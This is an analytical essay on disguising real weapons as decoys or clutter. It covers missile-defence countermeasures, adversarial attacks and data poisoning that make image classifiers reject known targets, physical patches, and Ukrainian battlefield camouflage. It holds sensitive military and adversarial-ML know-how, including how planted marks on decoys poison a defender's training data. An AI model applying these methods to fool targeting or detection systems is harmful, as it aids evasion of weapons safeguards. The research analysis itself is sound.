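In their 2000 study, Sessler and colleagues claimed that antisimulation would defeat the defence the United States was then planning. Lisbeth Gronlund, a member of their panel, set out the argument in a paper for the Nautilus Institute. The panel assumed that every planned sensor and interceptor would be in place and would work as well as the laws of physics allow. It then examined the differences a sensor might detect between a covered warhead and an empty cover, including radar reflection, motion, shape and temperature. It concluded that an attacker could readily make covers so that no difference the planned sensors could observe would identify the warhead. The defender would then have to shoot at every cover, and the attacker could release more covers than the defender had interceptors to hit.

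The panel's generous assumptions about the defence strengthen its argument, because more reliable interceptors would not make the defence work. But the panel also assumed that the attacker's engineers would get every detail right.

Critics concentrated on that second assumption. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who directed the missile defence programme, argued that a new missile power could not test its countermeasures enough to trust them, and that these doubts could deter it from attacking. Gronlund replied that the attacker could test the devices on the ground or from aircraft. She added that such states do not insist on reliability anyway, noting that the United States had declared North Korea's Nodong missile operational after a single test flight. Other critics expected the defence to adapt. Gronlund thought that new hardware would take years to build and test, and that the attacker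 would learn about it in time to respond because the defender was a relatively open society.

CSIS compares this confidence with the history of Cold War countermeasures and finds that working devices were expensive and slow to develop. By 1978, the United States had spent more than $1.9 billion, or about $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars, on its main programme for getting warheads past defences. The first countermeasures for the submarine-launched Polaris missile took nearly three years to deliver and could not have defeated Galosh, the Soviet defence system. The jammers and chaff worked at the wrong frequencies, and the decoys were too small for Galosh's low-frequency radars to detect. Soviet engineers also had trouble with inflatable decoys. In a 1961 trial, the operators of an experimental defence system could tell the decoys from the missile and intercepted it early, according to the system's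 chief designer, who had an obvious interest in the result.

The Polaris failure seems the most relevant to antisimulation. The Polaris designers had built decoys for a sensor that the enemy was not using, and only good intelligence about Galosh would have shown them the mistake. CSIS adds that a defender may be able to change his discrimination software faster than an attacker can redesign a countermeasure, and without the attacker's knowledge. Gronlund's reply about years of delay concerned hardware, so it does not fully answer this point. But no software can find a difference that the sensors do not record. The disagreement is therefore about whether an attacker can remove every measurable difference and be sure that he has.

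Most of the failures in the CSIS history involve chaff, jammers and decoys built to imitate a warhead, some of which had to survive re-entry. CSIS lists several types of enveloping balloon that the United States tested, but gives no results for them. The American Physical Society thinks that lookalike decoys might need flight tests, but that an attacker might be able to test covers for a warhead adequately on the ground, where nobody would see the tests. This favours the 2000 study on antisimulation in particular, although it is a judgement, not a test result. The society also says that the details of what North Korea and other states have developed are not public.

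CSIS also points out that American-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rejects a similar argument, that Israeli and American successes against Iranian missiles and simple rockets show that a defence of the United States would work. The objection seems sound for antisimulation, because a light cover works only where there is no air to slow it down, and shorter-range missiles spend less time there, or none.

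### What the intercept tests included

Flight tests could settle part of this dispute if they included disguised warheads. *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019) reviews the 18 intercept attempts by GMD and its prototypes in those years. Wright, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, had to infer from published video which objects were present in the latest tests.

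Two earlier flights, in 1997 and 1998, observed a group of objects without trying to hit any. The kill vehicle could not tell some of the decoys from the mock warhead. Wright reports that the later intercept tests did not include those decoys.

| Tests | Decoys | Ease of telling them from the mock warhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999–2000 (three) | One large balloon | Balloon about six times as bright |
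| 2001 (two) | One somewhat smaller balloon | Balloon probably more than three times as bright |
| March and October 2002 (two) | The same, plus two small balloons | Small balloons a half to a third as bright |
| December 2002–2005 (three) | Not relevant | Interceptors failed early |
| 2006–2007 (two) | None | No decoy balloons to tell apart |
| 2008 (one) | Planned | Balloons did not deploy |
| 2010–2013 (three) | Planned | All three tests failed |
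| 2014 (one) | Apparently two | Missile Defense Agency rated the task near its minimum level |
| 2017 (one) | Apparently one | Decoy clearly dimmer |

Brightness mattered because the kill vehicle detects only points of light until a second or two before impact, too late to change course by much. The testers also gave it the objects' expected appearance in advance, which is a little like testing a classifier on its training images. In the July 2000 test the balloon did not inflate properly, and Kadish said on camera, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody learned how serious the problem was.

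The main purpose of the tests was to show that a kill vehicle could find and hit an object at a closing speed of several kilometres per second, and the successful ones showed this. Wright describes no test in which the testers disguised the warhead itself, so the tests provide no direct evidence on whether GMD could cope with antisimulation.

Later assessments have not filled the gap. The American Physical Society's report, a revision of one from 2022, counts 20 tests since 1999, 11 of which destroyed their targets. It found that as of 2021 no GMD flight test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures, which include decoys and other penetration aids as well as deliberate movements of the target. According to the report, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not rule out, so the 44 interceptors now in place would be enough for between 8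 and 11 objects. The society does not expect a reliable defence against any but the simplest attacks within the 15 years the report considers.

The Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 version, pointing to a favourable report from the Pentagon's testing office and to recent successful tests, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The society's 2025 report quotes a later finding from the same office that GMD, with all its sensors and command systems, has demonstrated a capability against small numbers of missiles that use simple countermeasures. Both sides could be right, since the finding does not extend to the complex countermeasures that worry the physicists.

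Gronlund called in 2000 for an independent team to build countermeasures and for tests of the defence against them. In 2022 the American Physical Society's board was still recommending tests under real-world conditions, in its statement *Missile Defense Systems*. Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* reports that President Trump announced a larger, $175 billion defence system in May 2025, to be operational before the end of his term. The military has also ordered a new interceptor for GMD, expected in 2028 at the earliest, that will carry several kill vehicles instead of one. The society notes that this will let the defence shoot at more objects but will not help it tell which of them holds the warhead.

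## Experiments that push known objects into the reject class

The published missile-defence tests apparently never included a disguised warhead. Machine-learning researchers have run comparable experiments on image classifiers, in which they slightly alter an image that the classifier recognizes and check whether the classifier now rejects it. Most of these experiments used small photographs of everyday things and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network. Under those conditions the attacks usually worked. Printed patterns on real vehicles have worked much less well, although their makers wanted to hide the vehicles rather than pass them off as decoys.

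### Making a familiar object score low

Enevoldsen and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this kind of attack, using TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. They trained a small network of a common type called VGG on 20 of the categories and treated the other 180 as unknown. Across five choices of the 20, the network named the right category for an average of 84.2 percent of known images. They ran the attacks on the first of those five choices.

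The network had no reject category. Enevoldsen and colleagues measured an image's familiarity by its highest raw score, max s_k(x), and treated a low value as a sign of an unknown object. Before any attack, the probability that a randomly chosen known image scored higher than a randomly chosen unknown one (the AUROC) was 0.83.

False novelty attacks lower this score for known images, and false familiarity attacks raise it for unknown ones. Both use the network's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels move the scores fastest. The most effective false novelty attack reduced the overall size of the scores,

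√(s_1² + … + s_20²).

The highest score contributes most to this sum, so it falls most, but the attack also holds its rivals down.

A single step in that direction cut AUROC to 0.34, and an attack with many smaller steps cut it to 0.06. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the multi-step attack could change each pixel by up to 0.07 and the single step by only 0.04. False familiarity attacks lowered AUROC further, to 0.12 and 0.01.

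AUROC does not say how many known images a working system would reject, but it does set a minimum. Suppose the designer chooses a threshold that rejects half of the unknown images. Whenever a known image scores above the threshold and an unknown one below it, the known image outranks the unknown one. At an AUROC of 0.06 this can happen in at most 6 percent of pairs. If a is the share of attacked known images that still pass, then

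a × 0.5 ≤ 0.06, so a ≤ 0.12.

The system would therefore reject at least 88 percent of the attacked images. For the single-step attack, the same calculation guarantees only 32 percent.

A designer could respond with a much lower threshold. The single-step attacks never pushed the median score of known images into the bottom 1 percent of the original scores, so a threshold placed there would still accept at least half of the attacked images. But it would also accept nearly every unknown object it was meant to reject.

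Which attack was more effective depended on whether the attacker knew which images showed known categories. An informed attacker knows this and alters only the images he wants misjudged. All the figures above are for informed attacks. An uninformed attacker has to treat every image the same way, and for him false novelty was the better attack. Uninformed false familiarity attacks lifted the median score above 99 percent of the original scores but largely preserved the ranking, much as adding 10 to a known image's score of 12 and an unknown image's score of 8 would leave the known image ahead. Uninformed false novelty attacks destroyed the ranking because they lowered the scores of known images more than those of unknown ones.

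Part of this difference arises because the measure ranks images against each other, which a system with a fixed threshold does not do. If every score rose that far, such a system would accept at least half of all images at almost any threshold. The crew of a disguised tank knows that it is a tank, so the informed figures are the relevant ones, and they favour the attacker.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also tested whether they could tell known images from unknown ones by how each reacted to an attack. This gave an AUROC of 0.81, slightly worse than the plain score. They used one image dataset, one network and mainly one familiarity score, and say other combinations might behave differently.

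### Attacks on detectors and reject categories

A separate out-of-distribution detector can fail in the same way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, describe an "inlier attack", in which a slightly altered stop sign looks unfamiliar to the detector, which rejects it, so the car takes no action. They say they were the first to consider attacks on known inputs in this setting. Earlier work dealt with unknown objects getting past the detector.

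They tested four common detectors on three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The attacker knew the network and could change each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. For most detectors, the attack tried to make the classifier's probabilities as even as possible across the categories for known images, and did the opposite for unknown images. The table gives AUROC before and after the attack.

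| Detector | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold on the highest probability | 0.98 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.10 | 0.72 → 0.02 |
| ODIN, a refined version of that threshold | 0.99 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.28 | 0.84 → 0.21 |
| Mahalanobis, based on distance from each category's average features | 0.98 → 0.70 | 0.89 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.18 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.25 | 0.88 → 0.03 |

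These figures overstate what a tank crew could achieve, because the attacker altered both known and unknown images. But the attack clearly did some of its damage by changing the known ones. In Chen and colleagues' plot of outlier exposure scores on CIFAR-10, the known images moved towards zero confidence under attack.

The attack was much less effective on traffic signs, possibly because they look very little like the photographs of rooms, textures and animals that served as unknown objects. If so, target classifiers would be more vulnerable, because armies build decoys to resemble weapons and a tank probably differs little from a good decoy.

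Another of their tests shows that causing a wrong label does not reliably cause a rejection. They attacked the classifier in the usual way, aiming only for a wrong category, and counted how often the detectors rejected the altered images. The highest rate was about 13 percent on CIFAR-10 and 8 percent on CIFAR-100, at a threshold that rejects 5 percent of unaltered known images. The classifier usually gave its wrong answer with high confidence. A crew that makes its tank look like a truck therefore can't count on the tank being rejected as well.

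OpenMax, the method that adds a category for unknown objects without any training examples, has a weakness of its own. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, set out the calculation. OpenMax keeps a share w_k of each known category's score and moves the rest to the unknown category:

s_unknown(x) = Σ s_k(x) × (1 − w_k).

The share w_k falls as the object's features move away from the average for category k. Suppose a tank has a tank score of 10 and negligible scores in the other categories. If w is 0.9, the tank category keeps 9 points and the unknown category gets 1. If an alteration to the tank lowers w to 0.4, the tank category keeps 4 points and the unknown category gets 6. The classifier then rejects the tank, even though its original tank score has not changed.

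Shao and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR-10 categories, treated the other four as unknown, and altered all the images to change the predicted label, not specifically to get known images rejected. Accuracy on the known categories fell from 96.0 to 31.8 percent, and AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.52. At that AUROC, OpenMax could barely separate known images from unknown ones, but the figure does not show how many known images it rejected. Some of the damage may have come from noise, because the single-step attack allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. In the TinyImageNet experiment, changes of about that size brought AUROC close to 0.5 regardless of the attack's goal, because very noisy images get more or less random scores.

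The closest evidence for a trained decoy class comes from ordinary error-specific attacks. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) illustrates one with altered CIFAR-10 images that a network labels "cat" with an average confidence of 1.00, whatever they really show. If "cat" were "decoy", the system would dismiss them all. The comparison is imperfect because cats and aeroplanes differ far more than tanks and decoys, although that difference should make the CIFAR-10 attack harder.

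Their main experiments test the opposite deception, in which an unknown object passes for a known one. Detectors that caught nearly 85 percent of unaltered unknown images missed up to 99.8 percent of altered ones. An army might want its decoys accepted and its tanks rejected at the same time. When Enevoldsen and colleagues combined the two informed attacks, they reversed the ranking almost completely.

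### Cues planted on decoys

All of these attacks target a classifier that has already been trained, whereas a poisoning attack interferes with the training data. A Belfer Center report on attacks against AI warns that data can be "weaponized" in this way and calls for changes in how organizations collect and store it. An army that makes decoys has an easier way to poison the data than gaining access to the defender's computers, because the defender photographs the decoys and labels them correctly. If many of the decoys carry the same unnecessary mark, the classifier may learn that the mark means "decoy".

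The defender has good reason to collect these pictures. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) mention in a note that enemy deception could give the defender examples to train on immediately. They count this as an advantage, and it is one against decoys meant to pass for real weapons, but the enemy chose what those examples look like.

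Invented counts can show how large the effect might be. Take the earlier model with three cues, in which a vehicle with a hot engine, fresh tracks and visible crew had a likelihood ratio of 126. Suppose the adversary puts a distinctive mark on his decoys, and the defender's training set shows it on 200 of 500 decoys and on 5 of 500 real vehicles. The likelihood ratio for the mark alone is

(5/500) / (200/500) = 0.01 / 0.4 = 1/40.

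If the mark occurs independently of the other cues, adding it to a real vehicle that hides nothing lowers the ratio to 126/40 = 3.15 and the model's rating from 99 to 76 percent real. The vehicle would probably still be targeted. If the crew also sweeps away the tracks, the rating drops to 8 percent, compared with 78 percent if they hide the tracks without adding the mark.

The adversary gains most if he keeps the mark off his real vehicles until he needs it. If none of the 500 real vehicles had carried it, a model using the raw counts would rate anything with the mark 0 percent real. Designers often add 1 to every count to prevent this. The ratio for the mark would then be 1/201, and a vehicle that carries the mark and hides nothing would be rated 39 percent real. Real vehicles without the mark become slightly easier to recognize, because its absence is now evidence that they are not decoys.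 With the original counts, its absence multiplies the odds that a vehicle is real by 0.99/0.6 = 1.65.

The advantage lasts only until the defender finds out. Suppose he identifies 50 real vehicles that carry the mark and adds them to the training set. The mark then appears on 55 of 550 real vehicles, and its ratio rises from 1/40 to 1/4.

| Real vehicle | Hides nothing | Hides its tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
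| Without the mark, in the original model | 99% real | 78% real |
| With the mark, after training on marked decoys | 76% real | 8% real |
| With the mark, after 50 disguised vehicles join the training set | 97% real | 47% real |

Finding those 50 vehicles may be difficult because the classifier directs attention away from them. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that retraining usually defeats an object-hiding attack once someone has noticed it, but that the attacker designs it to go unnoticed.

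A neural network might ignore the mark if other features already separate the decoys well, or rely on it more heavily than the counts justify, because it does not multiply likelihood ratios. One of RAND's radar experiments at least shows that retraining can change how a network responds to an object the adversary has added. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find and name ten types of military vehicle in radar images, and it scored 57 percent on a measure that covers both tasks. When they simulated a corner reflector, a piece of metal about a foot wide that returns a strong radar echo, at the centre of each vehicle, the score dropped to 32 percent. After retraining on vehicles with reflectors, it recovered to 56 percent.

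In that experiment, the defender's network learned to recognize vehicles despite the reflector. If the new training images had shown reflectors only on decoys, the same procedure might have taught the network to treat a reflector as a sign of a decoy. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and all their reflectors were simulated.

### From altered pixels to vehicles

An attacker in the field has to change the vehicle itself, and the change may not remain effective once the air, the lens and the software have altered the image. Most physical experiments have attacked object detectors, which find and label objects in one operation. A detector discards candidates with low scores, so making it miss a vehicle is much like triggering threshold rejection.

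The RAND team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American military systems than academic research implies. They tested such attacks with a Jeep, a camera drone and printed patches, which are colourful patterns computed to cause errors in a particular network. They attacked three detectors, each trained on different overhead images, with complete knowledge of all three. Digital versions of the patches cut detection almost to zero. The printed patches interfered with the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

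Even the successful patches had modest effects. In the examples the study shows, the detectors registered the patched Jeep as two separate objects, and a commander might well still attack two suspicious objects in the same place. One detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch, an accidental result closer to antisimulation. Its training images showed towns, and it had no category for Jeeps. If that system had been set to ignore buildings, it would often have dismissed a real vehicle.

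The 100-foot limit depends on the camera because it reflects how many pixels cover the vehicle. A surveillance aircraft flies far higher but may carry a much longer lens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker facing long-range sensors might need patches the size of a football field. This seems right if the enemy sees the vehicle as a small blur, but less so if the enemy zooms in to identify it.

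Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, quantify the loss of detail. Their decal is 2 metres wide and contains 256 × 256 coloured cells. In an image where each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, it is only about 36 pixels across, so each pixel averages a block of roughly seven by seven cells, and any finer pattern disappears. They therefore designed decals without that detail, using only colours their printer could produce, and tested them first in simulated views from above.

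None of the detectors was very vulnerable to the decals. Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with a control of the same size, and the net success rate against detectors never exceeded 2.6 percent. The raw rates were higher, but mostly because any object on the roof had an effect, whatever its pattern. These results give an attacker little reason to design a printed pattern, but they mildly support throwing something over the vehicle.

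Networks that label every pixel of the scene were more vulnerable than detectors. In the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues found no sign that the printed decals worked, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate that the simulation had predicted. The true rate could have been as high as 13.3 percent. They also cite earlier work by Du and others, who put patches on and around real cars and reported that the attack did carry over to the physical world.

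Digital tests do not reliably show which attack will work best in the physical world. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with long printed strips laid on the ground around the car. The strips worked best in digital tests, reducing the detector's score for the presence of an object by an average of about 86 percent. Outdoors, the roof patch was more effective, apparently because the camera could see it more consistently. Simulating fog and other weather while designing the patches did not necessarily help, and sometimes made them worse. Physical conditions also cause problems outside aerial detection, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) notes that existing attacks often perform poorly when lighting and viewing angle change.

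How far these failures count against antisimulation is debatable. A patch depends on a precise pattern that a network happens to misclassify, whereas a disguise that copies a decoy can use much coarser features, such as outline, surface and temperature. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a 7-metre vehicle under canvas is 125 pixels long, and its outline remains visible long after a printed pattern has blurred. The crew also has no reason to keep the change small. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites earlier researchers' point that real attackers may not be limited to the small changes most academic work assumes.

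In RAND's experiments with sound, a crude method also worked better than a sophisticated one. Software that identified speakers was right 82 percent of the time. An attack calculated from a speech-recognition network reduced that to 70 percent, while lowering the recording's sampling rate, which requires no knowledge of any network, reduced it to 32 percent. The comparison with vehicles is limited, because a low-quality recording only has to cause errors, whereas a disguised tank has to make the software give one particular answer.

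Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing the enemy's network, using CIFAR-10 and a simple classifier with 73 percent accuracy. An attack with full knowledge cut accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the network's design, and had to build a substitute from his own images, still cut it to 18 percent. Blurring those images to imitate a different sensor made the attack only 2 points less effective.

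Those figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker could edit every pixel, any wrong answer counted as a success, and the researchers suspected that the uniformity of CIFAR-10 had made the substitute unusually accurate. In simulated tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the same change in the available colours strengthened the attack on some networks and weakened it on others. An army could not safely assume that a disguise tested on one classifier would work on another.

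*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that attacks from academic papers may fail in real situations, and adds that an attacker with access to the computer system will often find an ordinary cyberattack more practical. That may be true of briefly hiding a vehicle, but most armies can get canvas to disguise it more easily than they can get access to an enemy's targeting software.

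Video gives the defender many chances to recognize the vehicle. RAND calculates that even a patch that works in 99 percent of frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, often enough for software to build up a track. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which may be roughly right for a pattern that flickers in and out of focus. But a tank that looks like a decoy in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so the classifier's errors would come in long runs and the tank might go unrecognized for much longer.

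Systems that use several kinds of sensor are harder to fool, because a printed patch does not change a radar image and canvas does not block radio signals. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining cameras, radar and intercepted signals, but they warn that a simple majority vote can fail. Their example is the Uber test car, equipped with a camera, radar and a laser scanner, that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed the pedestrian's classification at least six times, erasing the record of her movements each time. Whenever the label was "other", the software treated her as stationary. The RAND team infers from the accident report that the car was not combining its sensors at all and was using whichever one had most recently reported a detection. Against such a system, a disguise would need to fool only the sensor in use at the time.

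## Field tests and the war in Ukraine

No public source seems to document a fielded classifier detecting a real weapon and then labelling it a decoy. The nearest evidence comes from military exercises and the war in Ukraine. In some cases, software apparently failed to detect a real person or object. In others, soldiers altered a vehicle, presumably to confuse software, but outsiders cannot tell whether the changes worked.

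### Marines under a cardboard box

The best-known field test comes from an anecdote in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which Scharre heard from an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a detector to recognise people while a squad of Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they challenged eight Marines to approach from about 300 metres away and touch the system without being detected. The detector missed all eight, including two who somersaulted the whole distance, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who wore fir branches.

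The Marines exploited different weaknesses. A somersaulting man looks unlike the walking people in the training images, but he doesn't resemble any other object either. The man in the fir branches copied an object that the system was meant to ignore, so his case is the closest to a weapon disguised as clutter. But he probably counts as undetected, not as rejected, because a system built to find people would have had no output for a tree. If the system had also labelled boxes, its log would have shown one crossing 300 metres of open ground, which might have made someone suspicious.

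This was one early system with a week of training, so the result is weak evidence of how a current detector would handle a somersault. An American army exercise in Louisiana in August 2024 offers contrary evidence. According to Military Times' *How in-house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (2024), soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division flew a drone with target-recognition software called Shrike over the opposing side's parked vehicles. Major General Brett Sylvia, the division's commander, said that on a later flight the software could recognise a vehicle under camouflage netting from an exposed wheel, bumper or part of a windscreen. A person then approved or refused the fire mission.

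If Sylvia is right, the software may still detect a vehicle whose crew has covered nearly all of it. But the drone had a large advantage in this exercise because it had already scanned the opponent's vehicles. Sylvia also described what the software could find and gave no figure for what it missed. An exercise could supply that figure because the two sides can compare their records afterwards, which armies at war cannot do.

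### Trucks in zebra stripes

In late May 2026, Russian military bloggers began posting photographs of army trucks covered in bold stripes. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identifies Ural and KamAZ heavy trucks in at least two patterns, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of each truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. Commentators compared it to the "dazzle" camouflage of the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

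Ukraine was then using drones against supply trucks as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. One of them, the American-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000 and has software that helps find targets. Lenta.ru's *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026), a Russian news report, says that troops were experimenting with stripes that distort a truck's outline, to stop a drone's optics from matching it to the target parameters stored on board. The report relies on a Telegram channel, so even the purpose of the paint is partly a guess, although it is hard to think of another reason to make a supply truck so conspicuous.

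Two specialists interviewed by the broadcaster RFE/RL thought the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said a detector learns from labelled images to associate colours, patterns and textures with a category. Patterns missing from those images, he said, would "certainly have an effect" on its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution, meaning they no longer look like the training images.

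De Cubber also pointed out that designers keep military detectors narrow on purpose. A detector trained on military buses, for example, should not classify school buses as military. This narrowness probably helps the striped trucks, because a truck needs to be altered less to fall outside a narrow category.

Newdick describes the likely failure in similar terms. The software might not identify the truck positively, or might not do so to the level needed for a strike. That would be threshold rejection rather than assignment to a decoy class, because a truck in zebra stripes looks like no dummy that either side is known to use. The photographs show only an intention to deceive, and strike footage would not reveal whether the software had overlooked a truck or given it too low a score.

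Any effect would be limited to part of the attack. Humphreys acknowledged that a person can easily see a striped truck, and it is probably easier to see than a green one. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Newdick therefore supposes that the paint is meant for the search phase, before a person has looked. This is plausible for a drone like the Hornet, which reportedly lets an operator choose an object that software may have flagged, then flies the final attack by itself. One operator could supervise several such drones and might never look at the part of the picture containing a truck that the software had not flagged.

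Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which reproduces a France 24 report, quotes the researcher Branka Marijan on a further obstacle, thermal cameras. Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and stripes do not change how a truck looks in infrared. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks doubted that breaking up the silhouette would affect modern software, but thought that only combat would settle the question.

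Ukraine's Brave1 replied that the Russians were continuously testing camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to give specifics. Humphreys expected any particular paint job to be useful only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern, so that developers would have to retrain it again. The swirling design appeared soon after the stripes, so the repainting may already have begun. Each round of retraining might not take long, since developers can also train on simulated images, as Newdick notes, without waiting to film thousands of real striped trucks.

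The paint could even make the trucks easier to find. Newdick suggests teaching drones to hunt for the patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Suppose that 2 percent of military trucks carry stripes and that 1 civilian truck in 10,000 has markings the software confuses with them. The likelihood ratio of a striped truck being military is then

0.02 / 0.0001 = 200,

which is higher than the 126 that a hot engine, fresh tracks and a visible crew gave together in the earlier invented example. The result depends heavily on the civilian figure. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may start flagging a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. If 1 civilian truck in 200 had confusing markings, the ratio would fall to 4.

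Nobody appears to have published a comparison of losses among striped and plain trucks, and one would take a long time to become informative. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article that draws on The Telegraph, reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. If 5 percent of the trucks on those roads had been striped and the paint made no difference, about 6 or 7 of the 130 strikes would have hit striped trucks. A month with only 3 might suggest that the paint worked, but chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 11 percent of the time. Outsiders also don't know how many trucks carry stripes or which roads they use.

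### Tyres on aircraft wings

Russia had already tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers and strike aircraft parked with old tyres across their wings. Newdick's publication, The War Zone, suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones with image-matching seekers. Such a seeker compares its camera view with a stored picture of the target, so a low match has much the same effect as a low classifier score.

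In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example when discussing AI models and their data. With tyres on top of the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as official confirmation of the theory. Moore's statement is good evidence that American officials knew of models with this weakness, but in the quoted remarks she did not name a model, give an error rate or describe a Ukrainian weapon that missed an aircraft because of tyres.

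Her remark is therefore evidence that some software, which she did not specify, failed to recognise real aircraft. It is not known what those models classified the aircraft as instead. A model trained to ignore scrapyards might have classified a wing covered in tyres as one, but this is speculation.

Tyres suit the job better than stripes in one respect, because a parked bomber doesn't need to operate while covered in them, and the ground crew can remove them before a flight or rearrange them after a failure. Moore also observed, in Newdick's summary, that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on such a problem and gain very little once the pattern changed.

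### Decoy drones that carry warheads

The closest case to antisimulation in Ukraine may be Russia's use of decoy drones alongside armed ones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two Russian decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, that have flown with armed Shahed-type drones since 2024. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens their radar echo to nearly that of an armed drone. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks. He puts their price below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

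Ukrainian officials have said that some Gerberas carry small warheads, though it is unclear how many. An armed Gerbera needs no disguise, because defenders have learned to regard Gerberas as harmless, and a defender who could tell one from a Shahed would have a strong reason to let it go. Ignoring an armed Gerbera would be a mistake even if a classifier had correctly identified the type of drone.

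A simple comparison shows how much freedom the defender loses. Let q be the share of Gerberas that are armed, L the damage an armed one does if nobody stops it, and C the cost of shooting one down. Counting only money, and assuming that the interceptor always works, ignoring a Gerbera makes sense while

q × L < C.

Maurin prices the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500. If an armed Gerbera does $250,000 of damage, shooting at every Gerbera is worth the cost once more than 1 percent of them are armed. With a $500,000 missile, shooting down even a Gerbera known to be armed would cost more than the damage it prevents. Cheap interceptors therefore make it easier for the defender to stop relying on the decoy label. They also mean that the attacker can make the defender spend an interceptor on every decoy by arming very few of them.

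Real commanders have other limits, such as the number of interceptors within reach and the people at risk on the ground. The reports of warheads do not show that a defender's software labelled an armed Gerbera a decoy, or that anyone let one pass for that reason. The lens makes a Gerbera look dangerous on radar, so a defender who sees only the radar echo may never have been able to ignore it. The case shows that Russia has put warheads in decoys, possibly just to do more damage with drones it was launching anyway.

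### Sheds, wrecks and wooden launchers

Some Russian tanks in Ukraine look like buildings. Lrytas lists tanks with hangar-shaped shells of corrugated metal among the improvised defences against attack drones, along with flexible metal rods and spinning cables. The shells are meant to protect the tanks from explosions. A classifier trained to reject sheds might well reject one of these tanks too, much as one of RAND's detectors misclassified an ordinary Jeep as a building, but the article does not report that this has happened. A human operator would also probably notice a shed moving along a road.

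Wrecks would be a more natural model to copy, since they are common on battlefields and attackers don't want to waste drones on them. Newdick quotes an earlier War Zone article that describes hypothetical drones able to distinguish moving vehicles from still ones, to make sure that their targets have not already been destroyed or damaged. A crew facing such a drone could protect a working vehicle by stopping it, and scorch marks and a missing wheel would help if the drone also checked for visible damage. This is an inference from a proposed design, and none of the reports described here includes a working vehicle disguised as a wreck to deceive a classifier.

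Ukraine's fake Patriot air-defence systems show why armies may not yet have much reason to disguise real weapons as decoys. Two American air-defence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe decoys made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. Teams stay nearby to move the decoys and tend to them after a strike, which makes the Russians more confident that the target was real. By May 2025, Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still operating Patriots.

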